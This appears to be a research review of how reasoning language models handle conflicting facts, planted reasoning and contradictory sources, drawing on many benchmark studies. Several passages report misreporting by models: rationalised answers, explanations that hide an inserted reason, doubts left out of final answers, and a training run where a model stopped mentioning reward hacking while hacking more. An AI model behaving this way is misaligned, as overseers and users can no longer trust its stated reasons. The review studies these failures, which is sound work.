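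When a model changes the facts it states, this can look like rationalisation even if it doesn't know the correct ones. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and it answered yes 25 times out of 25. When they reversed the question, it answered yes 23 times out of 25. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 throughout, but it placed *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 for the first question and after 1999 for the second. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it gave years from 1987 to 2013. Honest guesses should fall before and after 1999 about equally often whichever way the question is asked, but these fell on the side that made the answer yes. The model expressed doubt about the dates in 32% of its traces and in none of its final answers.

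Nobody in these conversations expressed an opinion for the model to agree with. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no post-training, had a higher rate of this kind of rationalisation (3.25%) than the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B (2.09%). Training models to please people therefore can't fully explain it.

### Reasoning that the model did not write

If a model wrote its reasoning trace only to justify an answer it had already chosen, changing the trace would not change the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by inserting text into models' reasoning. They used 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

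The inserted text was a first-person instruction to leave Einstein off the list. It gave either a plausible reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, or an extreme one, that he was human and the model hated humans. The model then continued the reasoning and wrote its list. Afterwards the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

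| Model | Item in list, no insertion | Item in list, extreme reason | Item in list, plausible reason | Disclosed extreme reason | Disclosed plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The traces clearly influenced the lists, but the models' later explanations were usually unrelated to the inserted text. Models wrote that they had left Einstein out because he overshadowed other scientists, or because they wanted a diversity of fields. These explanations are rationalisations by the counterfactual test, because the models would have included Einstein without the insertion.

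One model could evidently still read the reasoning trace, because it described the "emotionally charged instruction" in its private reasoning section. This counts against the innocent explanation that the trace had been deleted and the model had to guess at its own reasons. Reluctance to repeat something offensive better explains part of the result, since Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason four times as often as the extreme one. This experiment doesn't show whether a model would be equally evasive about reasoning it had produced itself.

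The disclosure rates may also be too low. The study reports 30,000 follow-up questions, as many as there were insertions, so the researchers apparently also questioned models that had listed the item anyway. If none of those replies counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate among the lists that changed would be about 7% for the extreme reason and 63% for the plausible one. This correction makes little difference for the extreme reason, but it makes the result for the plausible one much less alarming.

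### Trusting a result over the steps

A trace can also contain good reasoning and a wrong result. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) tested which of the two a model follows. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit, so that the product ended in 389,714,262, and gave the model the question again with the altered trace.

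The model worked through the multiplication again. Its last step was an addition of two correct numbers:

**159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082 = 159,973,389,714,262**

The sum is too high by exactly one million, the amount the researchers had added to the earlier answer. The model had done all the work needed to get the right answer, then wrote down the planted one. Giving the earlier result some weight was reasonable, because long multiplication is error-prone and a result at the end of careful working is usually right. But the disagreement showed that one of the two calculations contained a mistake, and the false sum hid that disagreement.

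Cui and colleagues also altered one digit in each of six word problems. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong result every time, o3-mini never did, and o1's score corresponds to doing so in two of the six. When the prompt stated that the earlier thinking was wrong and should be ignored, DeepSeek-R1 still adopted the wrong result in about four of the six, and Kimi and Doubao still did so every time.

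Six problems are too few to estimate a rate. The altered reasoning appeared in the user's message, after the words "Below is your previous thought", so some of the trust may have been deference to the user. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original reasoning used to test every model, so the "previous thought" shown to the other models wasn't their own.

### What DeepSeek-R1 writes about a false passage

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined traces in which the model's knowledge conflicted with a document. The researchers took 100 factual questions and had GPT-4o mini write a false passage for each. DeepSeek-R1's reply contained the passage's false answer in 78% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, did so at the same rate. When the passage was irrelevant instead of false, DeepSeek-R1 replied in 94% of cases that it didn't know.

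One question was where travellers cross the Arctic Circle in Norway, and the passage gave the answer as Oslo. In its trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the Arctic Circle lies at about 66°33′ north and Oslo at around 59°55′. It added that the passage might contain an error and that the real crossing was much further north, near the Saltfjellet mountains. It then reasoned that the question was based on the passage, so "I have to go with what's written there", and answered only "Oslo".

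The model's stated reason for following the passage is probably its real reason rather than a rationalisation, because it would also explain the model's behaviour on the other questions. Reading tests often do ask for the answer according to a text. The trace looks more like the cooperative habit discussed in the previous section than like flattery. The answer was still flawed because it left out the model's doubts, so a reader planning a trip would not have learned of them.

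The 78% counts false answers, not traces that mention a conflict, so it doesn't show how typical the Oslo trace is. Replies averaged 219 tokens with a false passage and 199 with a true one. A brief remark would fit into 20 extra tokens, but long deliberation like that about Oslo can't have been typical unless the model also deliberated about true passages.

The model wrote much longer reasoning traces when the prompt contained mislabelled examples. The researchers showed it 32 pieces of text labelled positive or negative and asked it to label another, without explaining the task. Its accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell from 98% when all the examples were correct to 30% when three quarters were wrong, and 6% when all were wrong. With three quarters wrong, the average trace was about six times as long as with correct examples. In one of these traces, the model noticed that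 the labels didn't match the sentiment and eventually settled on a rule based on whether the number of *e*'s was even. The rule was absurd, but the researchers never said the labels were about sentiment, so looking for another pattern was a fair response to examples that didn't fit.

### How often the answer leaves out the doubt

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured such omissions on a larger scale. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, and Young examined the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither.

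How openly the models mentioned a hint depended heavily on its source. When the hint attributed the answer to a professor, the models usually said so openly, and the hint appeared only in the reasoning trace in 38.7% of cases. When the hint presented the wrong option as a prior answer, it appeared only in the trace in 72.2% of cases. If that difference is real, a user is less likely to notice that a model is following an earlier answer than that it is deferring to an expert.

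Young found these mentions by searching for keywords, and one keyword for the prior-answer hints was "consistent". A long trace can easily contain that word without referring to the hint, so the 72.2% may be too high. A short answer also has less room for any of the keywords, and an omission isn't necessarily concealment. Length can't fully explain why answers mention hints less often than traces do, though, because the models differed so much. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-R1, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports mentions in 95.5% of traces and 72.5% of answers.

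### From the trace to the cause of the failure

One could argue from traces like the one about Oslo that the model detected the conflict, because it appears in the trace, but failed to act on it. If this argument is sound, teaching models to detect such conflicts would be pointless, because they already do.

A keyword search of reasoning traces can count an accidental match or miss a paraphrase, and Young reports that the choice of classifier can shift measured rates by up to 30 percentage points. The Oslo trace is much stronger evidence than a keyword match because it identifies the false claim and gives the latitudes that refute it.

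Inferring that a model noticed a conflict because its trace mentions one assumes that the words reflect something in the model. A model could have learned to write "wait" or "that seems contradictory" because careful reasoning often contains such phrases. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and could often read the final answer from the internal activations long before the trace revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. Some of the written reasoning therefore treated the answer as undecided after the model had settled on it. But backtracking and sudden insight occurred almost only in responses where the activations also showed a large shift in belief. A visible change of mind is thus usually a sign of a real one, but there is less evidence that a passing remark reflects anything in the model when no change of mind follows.

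The last step is the weakest, because a model can detect a conflict and still fail for reasons other than inaction. It may misjudge which side is right, detect the problem only after its answer is settled, or be unable to act on what it has detected. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, correctly rejected a failed draft and still did badly on the problem. In the Oslo case, the model did act on a judgement that the user wanted the passage's answer.

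The argument that a model noticed a conflict but failed to act on it is strongest when the reasoning trace contains both the conflict and the right answer, and the model gives a different answer without explaining why. Even then, the argument applies only to that response. To show that a model's general problem is failing to act on conflicts rather than failing to notice them, an experimenter would have to ask it to report any conflicts and find that it reliably reports real ones without inventing others.

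### When the trace mentions nothing

If a trace doesn't mention something, we also can't conclude that the model failed to notice it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tried to recover the hinted option from a model's activations at the end of its reasoning, in cases where the trace never mentioned the hint. For a Qwen and a Gemma model, classifiers identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time. The information was still present in the model, although that alone doesn't show that the model used it.

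Training can also stop a model from mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small run that wasn't part of any production model, training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

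## Answering from sources that disagree

Suppose the farmer's chat contains the manufacturer's data sheet, which gives the hopper's capacity as 1.57 cubic metres, and a dealer's web page, which gives it as 1.75. The farmer asks how much grain the hopper holds, and the model answers 1.75 without mentioning the data sheet. The farmer hasn't suggested a figure and the model hasn't given one before, so the model is neither deferring to the farmer nor repeating itself.

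### Four steps that can fail

A good reply takes four steps:

1. **Retrieving both statements.** The model has to find both figures, which may be thousands of words apart.
2. **Recognising the conflict.** It has to notice that the figures can't both be right, as they could be if they described two different hoppers.
3. **Deciding between them.** It has to judge which source is more reliable, or conclude that it can't tell.
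4. **Telling the user.** It has to mention the disagreement if the farmer would want to know.

A failure at any of these steps could produce the answer "1.75". Asking about each source separately would show whether the model can retrieve both figures, and asking whether the sources agree would show whether it can recognise the conflict. Most experiments record only the final answer. Even a correct answer doesn't show that all the steps succeeded, since a model that never found the dealer's page would also answer 1.57.

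### Six kinds of conflict

The right way to handle a conflict depends on why the sources differ. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of conflict. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | How the sources differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | At least one statement is false | The data sheet gives 1.57 cubic metres and the dealer's page gives 1.75 |
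| Temporal | Each statement was true at its own time | The 2024 price list says £900 and the 2026 list says £1,050 |
| Inferential | The conflict appears only when the reader combines statements | The data sheet gives 1.57 cubic metres, and a review says the hopper fills 35 sacks of 50 litres each |
| Granularity | The statements are compatible, but one is more specific | One page says the hopper is metal and another says galvanised steel |
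| Perspective | The sources take opposing positions | One magazine recommends cone-shaped hoppers and another advises against them |
| Ambiguity | One name refers to different things | Two firms sell different hoppers under the same name |

The first example is an outright contradiction. In the inferential one, the reader can see the conflict only after multiplying 35 by 50 litres to get 1.75 cubic metres. Granularity and ambiguity involve no real contradiction, so a model that reported one would be wrong.

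The researchers' dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 samples. About 70% come unchanged from existing datasets. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting passages or added dates. The table shows how often six of the seven models tested answered correctly on the three kinds of conflict that have a right answer.

| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
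| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

One temporal question is which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One passage places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The other, dated December 2038, marks his 14 years at Macquarie University. He therefore arrived there in about 2024, so the right answer is Macquarie.

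The misinformation scores are harder to interpret. One question asks whether activating a certain enzyme, such as with the drug metformin, reduces lung scarring in mice. One passage reports a genuine research finding that it does, and two passages written by GPT-5 say the opposite. The model must answer yes or no, and only yes counts as correct. Nothing in the passages shows which one is genuine, so a careful reader with no other knowledge would say that the sources disagree and be marked wrong. The test mainly measures how a model decides between sources, and it doesn't allow the model to tell the user about the conflict instead.

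Some of the inferential labels are also debatable. One question is whether the Czech conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. One passage says that people who write instructional books on music are often very enthusiastic about it, and another says that a scholar's interest in chant can be historical or religious instead. The dataset's correct answer is "uncertain", which the model should give only if the evidence conflicts. But "often" and "can be" are compatible, so a model could reasonably give a different answer.

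The main results also lack scores for the same questions without the conflicting passages, so they show that models often fail but not how much of the failure is due to the conflict.

### Uneven summaries

Granularity, perspective and ambiguity conflicts have no single right answer, so the researchers asked for a summary and measured how evenly it drew on the sources. They used a separate small model to estimate how much each source raised the probability of the summary's wording, averaged over all combinations of the other sources. They then converted these contributions into an imbalance score, which is 0 if every source contributes equally and 100 if one source contributes everything. With two sources, the score is the difference between their percentage shares.

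GPT-5 scored 26.1 on ambiguous names, which would mean shares of about 63% and 37% if there were two sources. Across all seven models and three kinds of conflict, scores ranged from 20.2 to 41.5. An even split isn't always ideal, since one source may contain more useful information than another.

However, the models favoured the first source whatever it contained. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries about ambiguous names, the first source contributed 69.0% of the total, about twice an equal share. After the researchers shuffled the sources, whichever one came first still contributed 59.0%.

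### Signs of conflict inside the model

A model might represent a conflict internally and still answer as though there were none. To look for this, Yang, Liu and colleagues made a consistent version of each prompt by removing or replacing the passages that caused the conflict. They trained a simple classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to tell the two versions apart.

For most kinds of conflict, the classifier reached an AUC above 0.85 in the model's middle and later layers. This means that, given a random conflicting prompt and a random consistent one, it would rank them correctly more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-OSS-20B showed similar patterns. The researchers conclude that models often detect conflicts internally but still trust earlier sources too much, which would place the failure after the first two steps.

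The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because removing a passage changes more than whether the passages conflict. Temporal conflicts had only 2.26 passages on average, so the consistent version must often have contained just one. The rules for building the pairs don't hold the number of passages constant, so a classifier could separate such pairs by detecting whether there was a second passage. Even if the activations do encode the conflict, the model may not use that information, as with the hints described in the previous section that researchers recovered from activations.

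The signal was also much weaker for conflicts that take several steps to notice. Some samples paired news articles that framed the same event differently without contradicting each other outright. The classifier's score stayed close to chance on these samples, so the model may not have recognised the conflict at all.

The researchers then averaged the activations that each source produced on its own. When the model read all the sources together, its activations deviated from this average in the direction of the first source. Pushing them towards the average raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%, which shows that the activations affect the outcome. But a different push, which only increased the model's general reliance on its context, raised accuracy to 34.7%, so most of the gain may have little to do with balancing the sources.

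### Three capitals for one country

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, studied what models do when they have no basis for preferring one source. They adapted the needle test, which hides a relevant statement in a long, mostly irrelevant text. They hid three incompatible statements in 5,000 words from Wikipedia, for example that the capital of Xaltruvia was Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith. All the names are invented, so there was no right answer and nothing from training to help the model choose.

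Across ten models, an average of 82.6% of replies named a single option, 14.2% named more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Gemma 2 9B named a single option in 98.2% of its replies, and Qwen2.5-32B in 64.6%.

Kurfalı and Östling's claim that models "almost always fail to signal uncertainty" is too strong. In a pilot with 50 texts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to commit to one answer. The two researchers left both models out of the main experiment, partly to save money, so its averages cover only smaller commercial models and open models.

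The researchers also estimated how repetition, position and the names themselves affected the choice, mostly using the probabilities the open models assigned to the three names. The most probable name matched the one in the written reply only 67.9% of the time, but the written replies showed broadly similar biases.

**Repetition.** When a statement appeared five times instead of once, the odds of the model choosing it over either alternative rose by a factor of 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B and 63 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the three options were otherwise equally likely, the chance of choosing the repeated one would rise from a third to 54% for the 70B model and 97% for the 8B model. These figures are for statements that appear together at the beginning of the text. Some preference for repetition is reasonable, because a figure that a report gives once is more likely to be a slip than one it gives five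 times, but repeated copies of a claim aren't independent sources.

The paper's detailed results don't support the consistent bias towards recent statements that its abstract describes. When all the statements came at the beginning of the text, Llama 3.1 8B was about eight times as likely to choose the first as the third. When they were spaced out near the end, it was about 14 times as likely to choose the third as the first. The question came directly after the text, so being close to the question may matter more than coming last. Other models reacted differently.

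Models can be biased towards particular names for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. Llama 3.1 8B was strongly biased against Zequarith as the name of a capital, while Qwen2.5-3B was biased towards it over Dralveth. These biases also changed with the subject, so the same model could be biased against a name in a geography question and favour it above all others in a history question.

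### Longer texts and a looser instruction

Östling and Kurfalı (2026) followed up with *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, which used news articles and only two conflicting statements. In one example, an article names John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of the band Cinderfax, and another names John Ashwren. They gave 12 models texts of about 1,000 and 25,000 words and asked for the singer's name. The two statements were usually in different languages.

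The models gave both names in only 0.3% of replies to the short texts and 0.1% of replies to the long ones. Length mainly affected whether the models found a name at all. The share of replies that gave neither name rose from 0.9% with the short texts to 15.2% with the long ones, almost entirely because of the smaller models. GPT-5.2 gave neither name in only 2 of 2,400 replies to the long texts.

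The prompt in these tests ended with "Answer with only the full name," so the models may have noticed the conflict but named only one singer to obey the user. Östling and Kurfalı repeated some of the tests without that sentence. The table shows how many replies out of 3,000 gave both names, and it includes tests in which both statements were in the same language.

| Model and text length | Told to give only the name | Without that instruction |
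|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

When GPT-5.2 was free to explain its answer, it gave both names in 37.1% of replies, whereas before it had almost never done so. In those cases at least, it could retrieve both statements and had left one out because of the instruction about format. But it still gave a single name in the other 62.9% of replies, even with a text of only 1,000 words.

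Dropping the instruction also reveals an effect of length. Without it, GPT-5 nano's rate fell from 12.2% to 0.4% as the text grew longer. With it, the rate was already close to zero for short texts, so it could hardly fall further. GPT-5.2's rate may fall less with length, but the researchers didn't test it on long texts without the instruction.

The models that can reason before answering ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and they might notice more conflicts at a higher one. Models also find more contradictions when told to look for them, but the farmer would have no reason to ask them to.

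The language of a statement affected which name the models chose. The researchers kept the names and their positions fixed and swapped the languages of the two articles. If a model switched to the other name, and so stayed with the same language, language had determined its choice. Most models were less likely to choose a name stated in Russian, although they could generally retrieve the same facts from texts entirely in Russian.

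The paper seems to miscalculate when it concludes that factors other than language decided at least 90% of the choices. It assumes 1,200 comparisons for each pair of languages, but the design it describes has 1,200 across all ten pairs, or 120 each. In the long texts, GPT-5 mini followed English over Russian in 93 of the 120 comparisons and Russian over English in 4. For GPT-5.2, language decided 649 of all 1,200 comparisons, or 54%. Language therefore often decided the choice, at least between two otherwise similar statements.

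Real sources also differ in credibility, which should matter more than language or repetition. But Östling and Kurfalı cite work by Schuster and colleagues (2026) in which repetition could lead models to prefer an unreliable source to a credible one.

### Conflicts in real sources

Invented names make experiments cleaner, but people mostly encounter conflicts in real documents. *WikiContradict* (2024) gave five models pairs of contradictory passages from Wikipedia and had people judge the replies. All the models struggled to reflect the disagreement in their answers, especially when noticing it required reasoning. The prompt contained only the two passages, so the models' difficulty can't be explained by a failure to find them in a long text.

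In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 458 questions likely to produce disagreement. Language experts read the pages and classified the conflicts. They found no conflict for 161 questions, answers that complemented each other for 115, conflicting opinions or research results for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for only 5. The researchers chose the questions deliberately, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches. Still, outright falsehoods seem to be much rarer in top search results than in tests like ContextConflict.

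Short excerpts can also make compatible sources look contradictory. Search results for when Toyota "first came" mention 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles show that the dates refer to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. A model that reported a conflict here would also fail at the second step, by seeing a contradiction that doesn't exist rather than missing a real one.

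*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Its hardest set, SEAL-0, has 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three smaller models all failed to answer correctly in 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 with search tools answered 43.2% of them correctly. By spring 2026, Wizwand's *Complex information-seeking on Seal-0* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 50%, and LLM Stats' *Seal-0* listed Kimi K2.5 at 57.4%. The questions and answers are public, so some of the improvement may come from models with web access, which could find the answers online.

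Low scores on these questions may have causes other than conflicting sources. On a broader set of 254 questions, o3 answered 34.7% correctly when the search results conflicted but included the correct answer, and 30.0% when they contained no correct answer. The questions are also difficult in themselves. GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% correctly even when Pham and colleagues gave it the helpful documents without any distracting ones.

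Conflicting search results can make a model less accurate. On questions where the results conflicted, DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.6% correctly from memory but only 12.5% when the prompt included the results, which apparently led it to abandon some correct answers. More reasoning didn't reliably help other models. On the SEAL-0 benchmark, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but these are differences of only a few questions.

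In another version of the test, which mixed one helpful document with others that looked relevant, some models struggled even to find the helpful one. When that document came first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 distracting documents to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

People find these questions hard too. Five language-technology researchers averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, with free use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question. Given five pages for each question, one right and four conflicting or misleading, they averaged 50.4%. The best model in that comparison, o3, scored 28.0%.

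SealQA scores whether the main answer is correct. A model that picks the right page and never mentions the others gets full credit, so the results don't show whether models tell users that sources disagree.

### When one answer is enough

Models don't always need to tell users that sources disagree. Cattan and colleagues propose a different response for each kind of conflict. When opinions or research results conflict, the model should summarise the different views neutrally. When some information is outdated, it should give the latest answer and may mention the older one. It should disregard misinformation and answer from reliable sources. The researchers found that models often answered accurately but didn't respond in the way suited to the conflict.

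These rules assume that the model knows which kind of conflict it faces. Often it can only estimate. Suppose the manufacturer's data sheets are right 95% of the time and the dealer's pages 80% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that one of the two capacities must be correct. The sources can disagree in two ways. Either the data sheet is right and the dealer wrong, with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, or the reverse, with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The chance that the data sheet is right is therefore:

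**0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83**

The model should still answer 1.57, but the disagreement lowers its justified confidence from 95% to 83%. If the farmer is about to order a season's supply of sacks, a one-sentence warning is worth including.

A clearly dated correction, however, can settle a conflict. Suppose the manufacturer has published a notice saying that the hopper holds 1.57 cubic metres and that an earlier edition of the data sheet gave 1.75 by mistake. The notice explains why the dealer's page says 1.75, so that page is no longer evidence against 1.57, and the model can answer 1.57. An explanation can settle a conflict even without an official correction. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, one page says that the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out on 30 May 2017. Another says that it ran from 4 April to 30 May, which suggests that the first page gave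 the end date instead of the start date.

The most recently published page doesn't always have the most recent information. When Cattan and colleagues searched for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, one page gave 37, another gave 38, and a third listed 32 up to 2022 plus three more, for a total of 35. A new page can copy an old count, and two up-to-date pages can use different counting methods. Unless the model can tell which page is current, it should give the most likely figure and say that counts vary.

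Correcting an earlier answer without saying so can also be wrong when the correction is certain. Suppose an earlier reply gave the hopper's capacity as 1.75 cubic metres, and the farmer bought 35 sacks based on that figure. The model should say that the figure has changed, because the farmer now has more sacks than the hopper can fill.

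## Finding contradictions in a long text when asked

In ordinary question answering, a model may leave out a conflict because nobody asked about it. When a user does ask for contradictions, the model still has to find them, which is much harder than finding a fact. If the farmer asks for the hopper's capacity, the model can look for passages about capacity, but if the farmer pastes in the records of every machine on the farm and asks whether anything is inconsistent, the model has no subject to look for. A contradiction is a relation between passages, each of which may look normal by itself.

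### Counting the combinations

Suppose a text contains 2,500 statements. To find one fact, a reader has to check each statement at most once, which makes 2,500 checks. A contradiction between two statements could involve any pair, and the number of pairs is:

**2,500 × 2,499 ÷ 2 = 3,123,750**

Some contradictions appear only when the reader combines three statements. The number of possible triples is:

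**2,500 × 2,499 × 2,498 ÷ 6 = 2,601,042,500**

If the text doubles in length, the number of checks for a single fact doubles, but the number of pairs grows about fourfold and the number of triples about eightfold.

Nearly all of the 2.6 billion triples join unrelated statements, such as the hopper's capacity, the age of a tractor and the price of a fence. A reader who first sorts the statements by subject can ignore these triples. The large number of triples therefore makes the search method important, but it doesn't limit what a model can do.

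### Fifteen conflicts in 700 memos

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind SealQA, tests whether models can find contradictions in packets of 700 short memos. Each packet contains 2,500 statements about people, organisations, objects and the relationships between them. Fifteen of the memos contain a claim that conflicts with other memos, and the model has to name exactly those fifteen. It can find the conflicts only by comparing memos.

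In the researchers' example, one memo names Ms Lee as the teacher of Algebra 101, a second gives her a slot on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third gives the teacher of Algebra 101 a slot on Friday at 2 p.m. A search for "Ms Lee" would miss the third memo, and a search for "Algebra 101" would miss the second. The model has to use the first memo to connect the other two, then compare their slots. A real teacher could have both slots, so the memos conflict only if each teacher has just one. A perfect score in one of the tests shows that a model could work out which memos the researchers meant to conflict.

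To make a packet, the researchers started with 450 basic facts and derived 440 further claims by combining those facts in pairs. They falsified 15 of the derived claims by replacing the last item with another of the same kind, such as a different time. The true derived claims look just like the false ones.

The researchers tested each model alone and with four tools that let it search the packet, run programs or make further calls to a model. The table describes how GPT-5.6 Sol typically worked with each tool, and the costs are also for that model.

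| Method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost per packet | GLM-5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the packet and answering directly | 44% | $1.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Building one table of facts and checking it with a script (mini-swe-agent) | 100% | $0.58 | 58% | 64% |
| Splitting the packet among further model calls (RLM) | 92% | $7.23 | 16% | 22% |
| Rereading parts of the packet many times (OpenCode) | 10% | $3.11 | 20% | 28% |
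| Searching repeatedly for related memos (ReAct) | 6% | $2.77 | 0% | 30% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got every packet right when a script combined the facts, so it must have interpreted the individual memos well enough. When it read the packet directly, all the memos were in its context, so its failures probably came from errors in tracking and combining the facts.

Repeated searching made GPT-5.6 Sol worse. A search for similar text tends to return memos on the same subject, but may miss the one that completes the chain. With OpenCode and ReAct, the model also read an average of about 2.5 million tokens per packet, out of a limit of 3 million, so it may sometimes have reached the limit before it could answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with searching. It never got a packet right by reading it directly, but got about three in ten right with either of these tools.

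The scoring is strict, because one missed memo or one false alarm makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model finds each conflict with the same probability *q*, independently of the others, and never names a wrong memo. Its chance of finding all fifteen is *q* multiplied by itself fifteen times, so a score of 44% corresponds to:

**q = 0.44^(1/15) ≈ 0.95**

On these assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol found about 95% of the conflicts by reading directly, and even the 6% score would mean finding 83% of them. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and some were probably false alarms. Still, a score of 44% doesn't mean that the model missed most of the conflicts. The test covered only five models, so its scores don't set a limit for others.

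Models can fail on much shorter texts if the filler resembles the evidence. In *Logic Haystacks* (2026), Sileo asked models to retrieve the evidence for a specified contradiction, and performance collapsed at 128 sentences. That is only a few pages, so length alone can't be the reason. Many needle tests are easier because the evidence stands out from the filler, as when the capital of an invented country is placed among Wikipedia articles.

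### Hard reasoning in short texts

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested whether models notice contradictions in short texts. They listed the distances and directions between invented places, then asked where one place lay in relation to another. Every list was inconsistent, and the model could either answer or point this out. A list with three places might put B 5 miles east of A, C 2 miles east of B, and C 6 miles east of A, though the first two distances put C 7 miles east of A. The map in the study apparently had 20 places, so a model might have to add up many distances to find the contradiction.

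The same models also answered questions about a list with no contradiction. The table compares their errors on east-west questions about that list with how often they reported the contradiction in the other test.

| Model | Wrong answers, consistent list | Contradiction reported, inconsistent list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 58% |
| o1-mini | 6% | 91% |
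| o4-mini | 0% | 99% |

GPT-4o probably missed the contradictions because it couldn't reliably add up the distances, since the models that added them accurately also detected inconsistent distances. Length can't explain its 15% score. The three models with reasoning training did much better on both tests than the two without it.

The 99% for o4-mini calls for some caution. The test had no consistent lists, so a model that called every list inconsistent would have scored 100%. The 380 questions may also all concern the same list, because 380 is the number of ordered pairs among 20 places.

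Models can also follow a chain of rules correctly but fail to report that another statement contradicts it. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open-weight models rules of the form "if X then Y". Most followed chains of up to 128 rules with almost no errors. In another test, the chain had only five rules, but the prompt also stated that the chain's second conclusion was false. Models without reasoning training almost never gave the expected answer, "indeterminate". Reasoning models did better but remained unreliable.

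However, the prompt didn't tell the models to answer "indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. A model could have noticed the conflict and still answered "true" because the chain of premises leads there. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer. In *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, Sainath distinguishes three reasons a model may wrongly answer a logical question about a long text: it may not use the relevant premises, fail to combine them, or be biased towards one of the possible answers. Such a bias could explain much of the result here, even though the texts were short.

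### Planted and natural errors in real documents

Tests built on invented memos and maps are easy to score, but people who check documents for a living deal with financial reports, contracts and scientific papers. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) had financial experts plant one inconsistency in each of 500 documents, and used 375 as a test. In one document, a town's free cash for 2023 is $32,813,163 in the text and $38,813,163 in a table. The researchers asked 11 models to list every inconsistency they could find and to quote the evidence.

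Such a list can be measured by its recall, the share of existing errors that the model finds, and its precision, the share of the model's reports that are real errors. If a document has ten errors and six of a model's eight reports are correct, the model's recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A model could reach perfect recall by reporting everything as an error, but its precision would be very low.

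GPT-5 found 64% of the planted errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. The table shows their recall for each type of document.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 88% |
| Credit analyses of planned bonds | 12,000 | 67% | 71% |
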